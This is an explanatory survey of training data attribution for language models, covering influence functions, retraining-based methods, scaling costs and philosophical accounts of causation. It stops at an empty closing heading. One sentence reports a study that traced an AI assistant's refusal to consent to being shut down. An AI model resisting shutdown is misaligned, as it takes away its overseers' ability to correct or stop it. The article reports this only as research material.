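# Training data attribution for the transparency, accountability and safety of AI systems

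## What training data attribution measures and how it is computed

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained machine learning model. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting text from enormous collections of documents. If one of these models tells a user that bleach and ammonia make a good cleaning mixture (together they give off a toxic gas), a developer might want to know which training examples led to that answer. Nobody can look this up, because the model holds only its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusted a little with every batch of text. Attribution methods try to reconstruct the link afterwards, usually by scoring every training example and ranking them.

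Several people might want that sorted list. The user wants an explanation of this one answer. The developer may want to audit the training set for other documents that teach the same thing or, if the model gives bad safety advice on many prompts, to find the source of that behavior and remove it. An injured person or a regulator may want to know who is responsible for the harm. They would all use the same numbers, but a rough hint about where to look can be enough for a developer searching for bad data and still be far too weak to assign blame.

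### Behaviour, unit and score

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks every attribution into three parts: a model behaviour, the training entity credited with it, and a measure of that entity's influence on the behaviour.

The behaviour, or query, must be expressed as a number. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, added up or averaged. Less likely tokens have a higher loss, so a token assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one assigned 1% has a loss of 4.6. The usual query is the loss on the answer about bleach, given the user's question. Anything in training that lowered this loss made the answer more likely.

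*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the open-source attribution library of the same name, describes a method for behaviours that can't be reduced to one sentence. The researcher has the model answer a prompt many times, and a second language model grades how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The grades are used to weight the answers in a loss taken from reinforcement learning, which the library then attributes in the usual way.

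Attribution methods most often credit a single training example, such as a document or a fixed-length passage, but they can also credit a single token, a whole source such as a website, or a stage of training. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict general text, and then *post-training*, in which fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning shape how it answers. The bleach answer might come from either stage or from an interaction between them, and many published studies cover only one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the origins of an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. A fine-tuned assistant had written the reply, but they computed the influences on the pretrained model.

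*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set of n examples and returns n real numbers, one score for each example. The size of a score represents the strength of the example's influence, and its sign shows whether the influence is towards the behaviour or away from it. The paper also points out that nearly all methods are additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. A developer who wants the contribution of a website therefore adds up the scores of its pages. Additivity is an assumption about how training works, and it fails in a small example below.

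### The leave-one-out effect and its shortcut

The most natural way to measure a training example's influence on a model's answer is to retrain the model without that example and measure how much the loss on the original answer changes. This counterfactual change is called the leave-one-out effect, and its modern use in machine learning goes back to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Computing it directly takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a corpus of millions of documents. Koh and Liang therefore borrowed the influence function, long a standard tool in robust statistics, which uses the finished model to estimate what retraining would do.

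The derivation also uses the *gradient* and the *Hessian* of the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and so how sharply the loss curves. The sharper the curve, the more a small shift in the parameters raises the loss on the training data.

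Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

1. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises the average loss plus $\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. Since $z$ already has weight 1/n in the average, setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it.
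2. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The parameters therefore move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$.
3. Treat this rate as constant all the way to removal and multiply by $-1/n$. The parameters shift by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$.
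4. Multiply by the gradient of the query's loss to turn the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on the query $q$:

$$\ell(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect their ranking and can be left out. The attribution score is then the gradient of the query, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the training example.

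With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the answer, so the example supported it. Conventions vary across the literature. Koh and Liang include a minus sign because they measure how *adding* weight to an example changes the loss, so supporting examples get negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses the sign again, so a positive score predicts that the model's confidence would drop if the example were removed. The sign also flips when the score is based on the answer's log-probability instead of its loss. A reader who doesn't check the convention could mistake the examples that most opposed an answer for those that most supported it.

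For example, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ is fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 with the squared loss $(x-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 8. Removing the 20 lowers the mean to 5, so the true leave-one-out effect on the parameter is −3. The gradient of the loss on 20 at $\theta = 8$ is −2 × (20 − 8) = −24, the Hessian is 2, and n is 5, so the formula gives a predicted shift of (1/5) × (−24/2) = −2.4.

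The estimate has the right direction but is a fifth too small, because the formula uses the curvature for all five numbers. Removing the 20 reduces the curvature to four-fifths of its old value, so the mean moves further. Dividing by 1 − 1/5 gives the exact change, −2.4/0.8 = −3. For logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, Park and colleagues give a correction of this type called the one-step Newton approximation.

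This error is negligible when removing one example among hundreds of millions, but it returns when removing many at once. Removing both 8 and 20 lowers the mean to 4, a shift of −4. The formula predicts −2.4 for the 20 and 0 for the 8, which sits exactly on the mean, for a total of −2.4. Even the exact effects of removing each one alone, −3 and 0, add up to only −3. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed adding second-order terms for this situation, since removing a group can move the parameters a long way and make a first-order estimate inaccurate.

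To test what the Hessian contributes, Koh and Liang computed scores without it for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When the score is just a product of gradients, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7. Many actually hurt, because they are quite unlike the test image in the features the model uses, and training on them makes the model less likely to label that image a 7. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, which constrains some parameter changes more than others.

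The derivation also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the model's parameters, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation and apply damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal, so that the matrix can be inverted. These changes make the result a somewhat less reliable estimate of how the model would differ if it were retrained on different data.

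### Retraining on many subsets

The most direct rivals to the formula do retrain, only not once per example. *Datamodels*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, start from random subsets of the training set. The researcher trains a separate model on each subset, records the query's value for each model, and fits a linear regression that predicts this value from a list of ones and zeros marking which examples were in. The coefficient of an example is its score. In the notation of Park and colleagues, with m subsets $S_j$, indicator lists $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ and query values $f_j$, the scores are the $\beta$ that minimises

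$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f_j\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

where the last term pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. Such a score estimates how much the example matters on average across random subsets, which is a slightly different thing from its effect in the full training set. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an oracle against which to judge cheaper methods. The catch is that a good fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

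*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are training examples and the payoff $v(S)$ is the query's value after training on the subset $S$. The share of example $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over every subset of the others, with all subset sizes counting equally:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

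The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit, and it can differ from the leave-one-out effect. If the training set holds two copies of the bleach advice and either copy alone would produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of one half. As Quirke and colleagues note, an exact calculation takes $2^n$ training runs, which is about a billion for thirty examples. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, and later methods based on it estimate the average from a sample.

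### Gradient methods

Methods in this family need a finished model (sometimes several), the training examples and enough access to compute gradients, but they don't require retraining on subsets of the data. Their scores estimate local sensitivity, which is how the query's loss would change if the weight of a training example changed slightly. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that sensitivity should be the goal in its own right when an investigator has the final model but knows nothing about the training run.

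The simplest method in this family is *gradient similarity*, which drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine similarity. The justification is that one training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, which changes the loss on the query by about $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ makes the answer more likely.

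Keeping the Hessian is harder, because for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries and is infeasible to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoided constructing it by using an iterative procedure to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient. The procedure runs once per query, after which each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. On large models, though, it can take thousands of steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

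EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the iteration with a structured approximation of the curvature. It ignores curvature between different layers of the network. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the signals coming into the layer and the gradients at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so one small table for the inputs and one for the outputs can replace a table covering every pair of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means two tables of about 17 million entries each instead of one with 280 trillion. EK-FAC then keeps the directions these tables define and re-estimates the curvature along each. Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Even with this approximation, they covered only one type of layer and could search only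 a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They reduced the computation further by pre-filtering documents based on words shared with the query and by reusing each training gradient for dozens of queries.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, approximates the network with a simpler model that uses each example's gradient as its input features. It compresses these gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves their dot products, and then applies the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. Park and colleagues report that on two small benchmarks, one of images and one of text, it can match datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation.

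The largest search of a pretraining corpus among these works belongs to TrackStar, the method of Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each example it does the following:

- compute the gradient of the loss over nearly all the model's parameters;
- divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already been tracking, so that a few outsized parameters don't dominate;
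- project the result at random down to 65,536 numbers;
- correct for curvature with a matrix that also plays down whatever all the queries in a task share, such as the wording of a question template;
- scale the list to length one.

The score is the dot product of two such lists. Because the last step normalises the lists, the score always lies between −1 and 1, and a score of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular change in loss. Normalising prevents training examples with huge gradients from ranking near the top for every query. The stored lists do not depend on the individual query, so one pass over the corpus is enough for all later queries of the same kind. Chang and colleagues did this for a model of 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million examples, which meant storing about 24 trillion numbers.

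The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the query and the training example in the influence formula leaves the score unchanged. To first order, the effect of training on a document on the model's loss for an answer is therefore the same as the effect of training on the answer on its loss for the document. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, build on this inverse approach. They perturb the trained model to estimate how its loss on the training data would differ if it had seen the generated output during training.

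### Following the training run

The influence function formula uses only the model at the end of training. A document's effect may depend on when it was used in training, and Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that influence functions cannot distinguish removing a document early from removing it late. Trajectory methods use information from throughout the training run, so they need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and sometimes the exact order of the data and the internal state of the training algorithm.

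TracIn (2020) sums the gradient similarity between a training example $z$ and a query $q$ over checkpoints, weighting each term by the step size at that checkpoint: $\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$. It measures the immediate effect of training on an example but not how later training amplified or erased that effect. SOURCE (2024) approximates these later changes by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

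MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, drops that approximation and differentiates through the entire training run. The *MAGIC Attribution* page of the Bergson library's documentation lists three phases. The software first trains the model, saving its state along the way. It then computes the query's loss and its gradient at the end of training. Finally, it carries that gradient backwards through every training step, adding up a score for each example. This gives the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of each example, for that one run. Using the derivative to predict the effect of removing an example is still a straight-line extrapolation, as in the mean example.

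These methods therefore estimate something narrower than the ordinary leave-one-out effect. In *dattri-LLM*, a paper on another attribution library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) check scores against a trajectory-specific version of this effect. They replay the same training run without one sequence and measure the change in loss. A new run with different random choices could give a different number.

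The other limit is access, because outsiders get only the final parameters of models such as Llama and Qwen. Quirke and colleagues note that investigators can use MAGIC and SOURCE on these models only for fine-tuning they carry out themselves. Where checkpoints are available, Quirke and colleagues recommend coming as close to full differentiation as time and computing power allow.

### Comparing activations and comparing words

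Two families of methods need less computation because they don't use gradients. The first compares *activations*, the internal signals a network produces as it processes a text. A training document scores high if its activations are similar to the query's, measured by dot product or cosine. This takes only forward passes (running the model without computing gradients), and the activations can come from a different network than the one under investigation. Chang and colleagues include a similar method among their baselines, using Gecko, a separate model that turns texts into vectors for comparison.

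The second family is lexical search. The usual formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It needs only the text of the training set.

Neither kind of score estimates how the output would change if a document were removed from the training data. Cheng and colleagues say the link between similarity and the effect of removal is unclear, since removing a very similar document may change nothing. BM25 would give the same ranking for any model, including one that never saw the documents. Lexical search is good at finding support, meaning documents that state or imply the content of the output, which is what people want for some purposes. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), no single method was best across all tasks, and attribution methods had trade-offs with simpler baselines.

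### What it costs at scale

In a report researched in June 2024 and posted in January 2025, Cheng and colleagues asked what it would take to run attribution on a frontier model, with on the order of 100 billion parameters and 100 billion training examples. Their plan was to compute a compressed gradient for each example once, store it, and search the store for every new query. Computing the gradients takes about as much compute as one more pass of training over the whole corpus. Storing 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion sequences would take roughly one petabyte (a million gigabytes) if each number fits in a single byte. Each query then requires computing one more gradient and running a fast approximate search, which is slower than generating the answer but feasible.

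The report acknowledges that nobody had tested this forecast on a frontier model and that the loss of accuracy from compression at that size was unknown. It estimated that efficient and accurate attribution for such models was two to five years away. It also considered saving the gradients during training to avoid the second pass, but those gradients come from the partly trained model, and the influence formula requires gradients from the final one.

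The two libraries from 2026 allow a partial check. On a single machine with eight A100 processors (a common data-centre chip), Quirke and colleagues completed attribution by gradient similarity for a model with 72 billion parameters, and by EK-FAC for one with 14 billion. The difference roughly reflects the extra resources needed for the Hessian. They estimate that collecting raw gradients during ordinary training slows it by about 17%, which makes the shortcut look practical. MAGIC is more demanding. For a run of N steps, its original scheme needs computing time proportional to N log N and very little disk space. Bergson adds a variant that reduces computing time to be proportional to N but needs disk space proportional to the square root of N.

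Liu and colleagues used dattri-LLM to run gradient similarity, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its last correction) and EK-FAC on larger models, of up to 110 billion parameters, with four H200 processors, which are newer and have more memory. They report an average throughput 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library. Part of the gain comes from storing gradients in a more compact form without approximation. A layer's gradient is a product of its incoming signals and its output gradients, so the software can store these two factors instead of computing their product. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, the factors take a quarter of the space when the text has 512 tokens, but the product is smaller when the text is longer than 2,048 tokens. dattri-LLM estimates the resources each method would need for each layer and operation, and uses the one that needs less.

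These speed runs each scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. TrackStar's corpus was about 600,000 times larger, and the corpus that Cheng and colleagues had in mind has about 160 times as many sequences as TrackStar's. The forecast therefore looks sound for model size but remains mostly untested for corpus size. Architecture is another obstacle. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Quirke and colleagues state that Bergson does not track the experts, or the router that chooses among them, in the latest mixture-of-experts layouts.

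Narrower attribution jobs need far less compute or storage. If a developer fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on (an adapter) and leaves the main parameters unchanged, attribution can work on the adapter only, so the gradient for each example has orders of magnitude fewer values. With few queries, the gradients don't need to be stored. Bergson can stream through the training set and keep only the scores, but each new batch of queries then requires another pass.

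### What attribution is not

Four other practices answer neighbouring questions, and the word "attribution" often stretches to cover them.

*Feature attribution* explains an output by parts of the input. It might produce a heatmap that highlights the word "cleaning" in the user's question, but the heatmap cannot show where the model learned the incorrect chemistry. Han and colleagues compare influence functions with such heatmaps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers the two separately, heatmaps as attribution to test features and influence functions as attribution to training samples.

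*Membership inference* tests whether a given document was in the training set. The result is yes or no, with some error rate. A document can be in the training set and have had no measurable effect on the answer about bleach.

A *provenance record* is a log of where the data came from and how the developer processed it. It can show when a forum's text entered the corpus and which filter it went through first, but it doesn't estimate how the forum affected the model. Attribution depends on such records more than is apparent from its formulas, because a method can only rank documents that somebody kept, and a top-ranked passage is of little use to an investigator who can't tell where it came from.

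Many chatbots show citations beneath their answers. These usually come from a system that searches for documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Such a citation identifies a text in that input, which the user can open and check, but it gives no information about training. Even with a reliable page on household chemicals in its input, a model may still give an answer it learned from a different text during training.

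## When an attribution score describes a cause

People who work with attribution scores usually talk about them in causal terms. A high-scoring document "led to" the answer, or "taught" the model its mistake. The argument for talking this way is short:

1. If an outcome would have been different without something, then that thing was a cause of the outcome.
2. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the difference its absence would have made to the model's behaviour.
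3. Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect.
4. So the examples with the highest scores are causes of the behaviour.

Readers of a ranked list also tend to assume that examples with scores near zero are not causes. The argument doesn't contain this assumption, which is the easiest to refute.

### Fifty copies of a false claim

Suppose 50 documents in a training set give the same wrong opening date for a bridge. The model learns the date if its training data include any five of these documents, and doesn't learn it from four or fewer. Real models learn more gradually, but a sharp threshold keeps the arithmetic simple.

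Suppose a model gives a wrong date that appears in 50 training documents, and any five of them would have been enough to produce the error. Removing one document doesn't change the model's answer, so each document's leave-one-out effect is zero. The 50 effects therefore add up to zero, even though removing all 50 documents would eliminate the error. This is called overdetermination. A developer would have to remove 46 documents before seeing any change.

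The Shapley value does better here. A document changes the outcome only when it joins a subset that already holds exactly four of the other 49. A subset can hold from 0 to 49 of them, and the formula gives each of these 50 sizes equal weight, so each document gets 1/50. The shares add up to one, which is a sensible way to divide credit. But 1/50 doesn't predict the result of anything a developer might do, since removing one document doesn't make the wrong date 2% less likely.

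Step 1 of the argument is the law's but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test has a well-known flaw: it can reject a real cause when something else would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would call her throw the cause.

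Several formal accounts of *actual causation*, the causation of a particular event, differ in how they treat the 50 documents. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe a situation using variables and structural equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Here, each document has a variable for whether it is in the training set, and there is one equation, under which the model learns the date if at least five documents are included. On the earlier versions of their definition, something can be a cause if it passes the but-for test after certain other variables have changed, within limits that prevent Billy from counting as a cause. For any one document, removing 45 of the others leaves five, each of which is then necessary, so all 50 documents are causes.

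Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. All 50 documents were in the training set, so no single one counts as a cause. A cause is instead a smallest group of documents whose joint removal would change the outcome, which here is any 46 of the 50, and each document is only *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that these parts are often what people call causes in ordinary language.

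The NESS test, a legal account of causation, defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright developed it. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) calls this the most successful and influential recent work in the area. Any five of the 50 documents are sufficient for the wrong date, but any four are not, so each document is a necessary element of some sufficient set and therefore a cause. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalizes the test and reports Wright's distinction between this *weak* necessity and the *strong* necessity of the but-for test. The leave-one-out effect can detect only strong necessity.

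There is even a number to go with the verdict. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a "degree of responsibility" that he and Hana Chockler proposed, equal to 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the thing in question decisive. In an election won 11–0, five votes must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each winning voter gets 1/6. For the documents N is 45, which gives 1/46 each. Fifty of these add up to more than one, so they can't be shares of anything. Halpern concedes that the definition is naive and mentions an alternative that halves with every change needed, which would give each document about 3 in 100 trillion. (In this literature "responsibility" is a technical term and carries no moral verdict.)

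The order of training can also affect which documents count as causes. Suppose the model trains on five of the documents early and learns the date, then trains on the other 45 and learns nothing new from them. This has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example, with the 45 later documents in Billy's place. Halpern and Pearl handle that example by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. We can similarly add a variable for whether each document changed the model when training reached it. If we hold the 45 later documents at "no change" and remove one of the early five, the model never learns the date. Under this causal model, the early five are causes and the other 45 aren't.

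The NESS test has more trouble with such cases. In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning and drinking together look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that Pamela must also have been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that she dies whether or not that condition holds, and that the test never defines "sufficient". For training data, an investigator with only a list of the 50 documents can't tell the five that taught the model the date from the 45 that came too late, and so needs records of the run. Even then, the 45 later documents might have kept the model from forgetting the date.

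Philosophers haven't settled on a definition of a cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts twelve formal definitions in a single comparison and says that the Halpern-Pearl family is by far the most influential but has also been severely criticized. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl versions, so step 1 needs no change. A large leave-one-out effect, if it's real, is a good reason to call a document a cause, but a score near zero is a poor reason to rule the document out.

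### Removing, replacing and rewriting

"Without it" can mean several things. If a developer removes a document, either the training run gets shorter or another document takes its place. The developer could also replace the document with a corrected version, or cut only the sentence with the wrong date. Deletion might leave the model unsure when the bridge opened, while a correction might teach it the right year. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites retraining experiments in which removing or anonymising mentions of an entity held back the learning of facts.

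An example's effect depends on what, if anything, would have replaced it, even in the one-parameter model from the previous section, which fits a mean to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. Removing the 20 shifts the mean from 8 to 5, while replacing it with a 10 shifts the mean only to 6. To estimate the effect of a replacement, the influence formula uses the gradient of the old example minus that of the new one, which gives (1/5) × (−24 + 4)/2 = −2. The estimate is exact here because the replacement changes neither the number of examples nor the curvature.

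Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives were available. In another of Wright's cases, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and a second discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. Halpern points out that whether the second defendant is a cause depends on what the first could have done. The second's 13 units never make a difference if the first could only discharge 15 units or none, but they do if the first could have discharged 4. The same applies if two web pages repeat a wrong date 15 and 13 times and a model needs 14 repetitions to learn it. The second page is not a cause if the developer can only keep or drop whole pages, but it is if the developer could have trimmed the first page to four repetitions.

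Timing matters too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that follow the training run, and they define the effect to be estimated as the change in the final loss when training skips one example at one particular step. A model that reads the same document in three passes over the data therefore has three such effects for it. To first order, the effect of skipping example $z$ at step $t^*$ on the loss for query $q$ is

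$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$ and $T$ the end of training. The gradient on the right is the push that the skipped example would have given the parameters. Each later step then multiplies that push by the bracketed factor. In the one-parameter model the Hessian is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the factor is 0.8. After ten more steps 11% of the push is left, and after thirty about 0.1%. In a neural network the loss curves downwards in some directions, and there a push can grow instead.

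Early effects are also harder to estimate. Deng and colleagues found that the error grows with the learning rate (the step size) and the amount of training still to come. Much of the error comes from a fixable mismatch. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, which also uses past gradients in each step. For a small Llama model fine-tuned at the lowest of three learning rates, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when the formula was corrected to match AdamW. At the highest learning rate, the correlation was only 0.28 even with the corrected formula.

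### The same data with another seed

Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. If a developer removes a document, retrains with a new seed and gets a different answer from the model, the new seed may have caused the change, not the document's removal.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose making the randomness of training part of the definition of influence. They treat a training set as determining a distribution of possible models, from which each training run draws one. An example's influence is then the difference between two distributions of the query's value, one for models trained with the example and one for models trained without it. That difference can be measured in several ways. *Mean influence* compares the averages of the two distributions,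 and *variance influence* compares their spreads. *Wasserstein influence* measures how far probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it also picks up changes in shape.

These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small regression experiment, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point barely changed the average but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, and that point had the largest Wasserstein influence.

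Computing the second distribution directly would require retraining many times for each example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead train several models on the full data, use an attribution method to estimate how each would shift without the example, and compare the shifted models with the originals. On a small dataset on concrete strength, the predicted distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution of models retrained on the reduced data.

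They also use the idea to defend the leave-one-out effect, which influence functions had failed to predict in earlier studies. They write that it "is not broken, just noisy". Suppose, as a made-up example, that removing a document raises the average loss on the query by 0.01, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 800 training runs with the document and another 800 without it to make the shift twice its standard error. The difference between one run with the document and one without it would be mostly noise, however good the attribution method.

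Accounting for random seeds also changes the bridge example slightly. If the model needed all 50 documents to produce the wrong date in 2% of runs and only five in the others, removing any one document would lower the chance of the wrong date by two percentage points, so each document would have a small effect instead of none.

But the person asking may not care about a distribution of models. Halpern separates general causal statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from statements about one event, such as that David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer. Distributional attribution gives statements of the first kind, such as that including a document tends to make models give a certain answer. Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer wants to know about the one model that gave it. Repeating that model's training run with the same seed but without the document comes closer, though the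 result then depends on arbitrary random choices.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Step 3 of the argument has the most technical problems, because large neural networks break the formula's assumption that training ended at a single best setting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the formula estimates instead. They start from true leave-one-out retraining and move to the computed score in five steps, each of which opens up a discrepancy:

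- **Warm start.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, while the formula looks at what happens near the parameters the model already has. With one best setting both would end in the same place, but with many they can end far apart.
- **Proximity.** The damping constant in the formula amounts to a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, further training without the example would also keep improving the model on everything else. The formula leaves that improvement out.
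- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from a tiny change in weight to full removal.
- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Linearisation and solver error are mistakes in the ordinary sense. The other three change the quantity under estimation. Bae and colleagues call the new quantity the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, then the PBRF for an example $z$, with input $x$ and correct output $y$, is the $\theta$ that minimises

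$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,\ell\big(f(\theta,x),y\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the whole training set close to the old outputs. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, the difference between the loss at the new output and a linear approximation of the loss around the old output. It is zero when the output hasn't changed. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which stands in for removing $z$ (with $\epsilon = 1/N$). The last term is the damping penalty.

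Informally, the PBRF is what one gets by taking the finished model and making it worse at one document while changing everything else as little as possible. This edits an existing model and doesn't reconstruct the model that training without the document would have produced. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts the same reading and describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation to the effect of retraining without the document.

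Bae and colleagues tested this on small networks by removing 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the table gives the correlation between the change in test loss predicted by influence functions and the change measured in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
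| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples per network, the individual figures are rough, but the columns differ clearly. Influence functions predicted the PBRF well and true retraining hardly at all. The correlation of *ranks* with the PBRF, which matters for ranked lists, was lower for some networks and only 0.52 for LeNet. For logistic regression, where the classical assumptions hold, all five discrepancies were small. In the study's only language model, a two-layer transformer, non-convergence contributed the most. This is a concern for large language models, because developers also tend to stop training them before convergence.

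Bae and colleagues consider influence functions arguably more useful than leave-one-out retraining in one respect. Retraining beyond the point where the original run stopped mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer, which is irrelevant to a question about the example. They also show that the PBRF works for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require an exact reconstruction of the training history.

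Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different defence. They prove that if training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles in a local minimum, the exact derivative of the training run converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't assume a single best setting of the model's parameters. On the concrete data, the correlation between the derivative and the formula reached about 90% late in training. The result is encouraging for small models trained for a long time, but developers train large models under very different conditions.

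Neither defence helps with the 50 documents. The first term of the PBRF penalises changes to the model's outputs on all the documents with the wrong date. Making the model worse at one of them would also change its outputs on the other 49, so the penalty limits the change and the score stays small.

### Training in several stages

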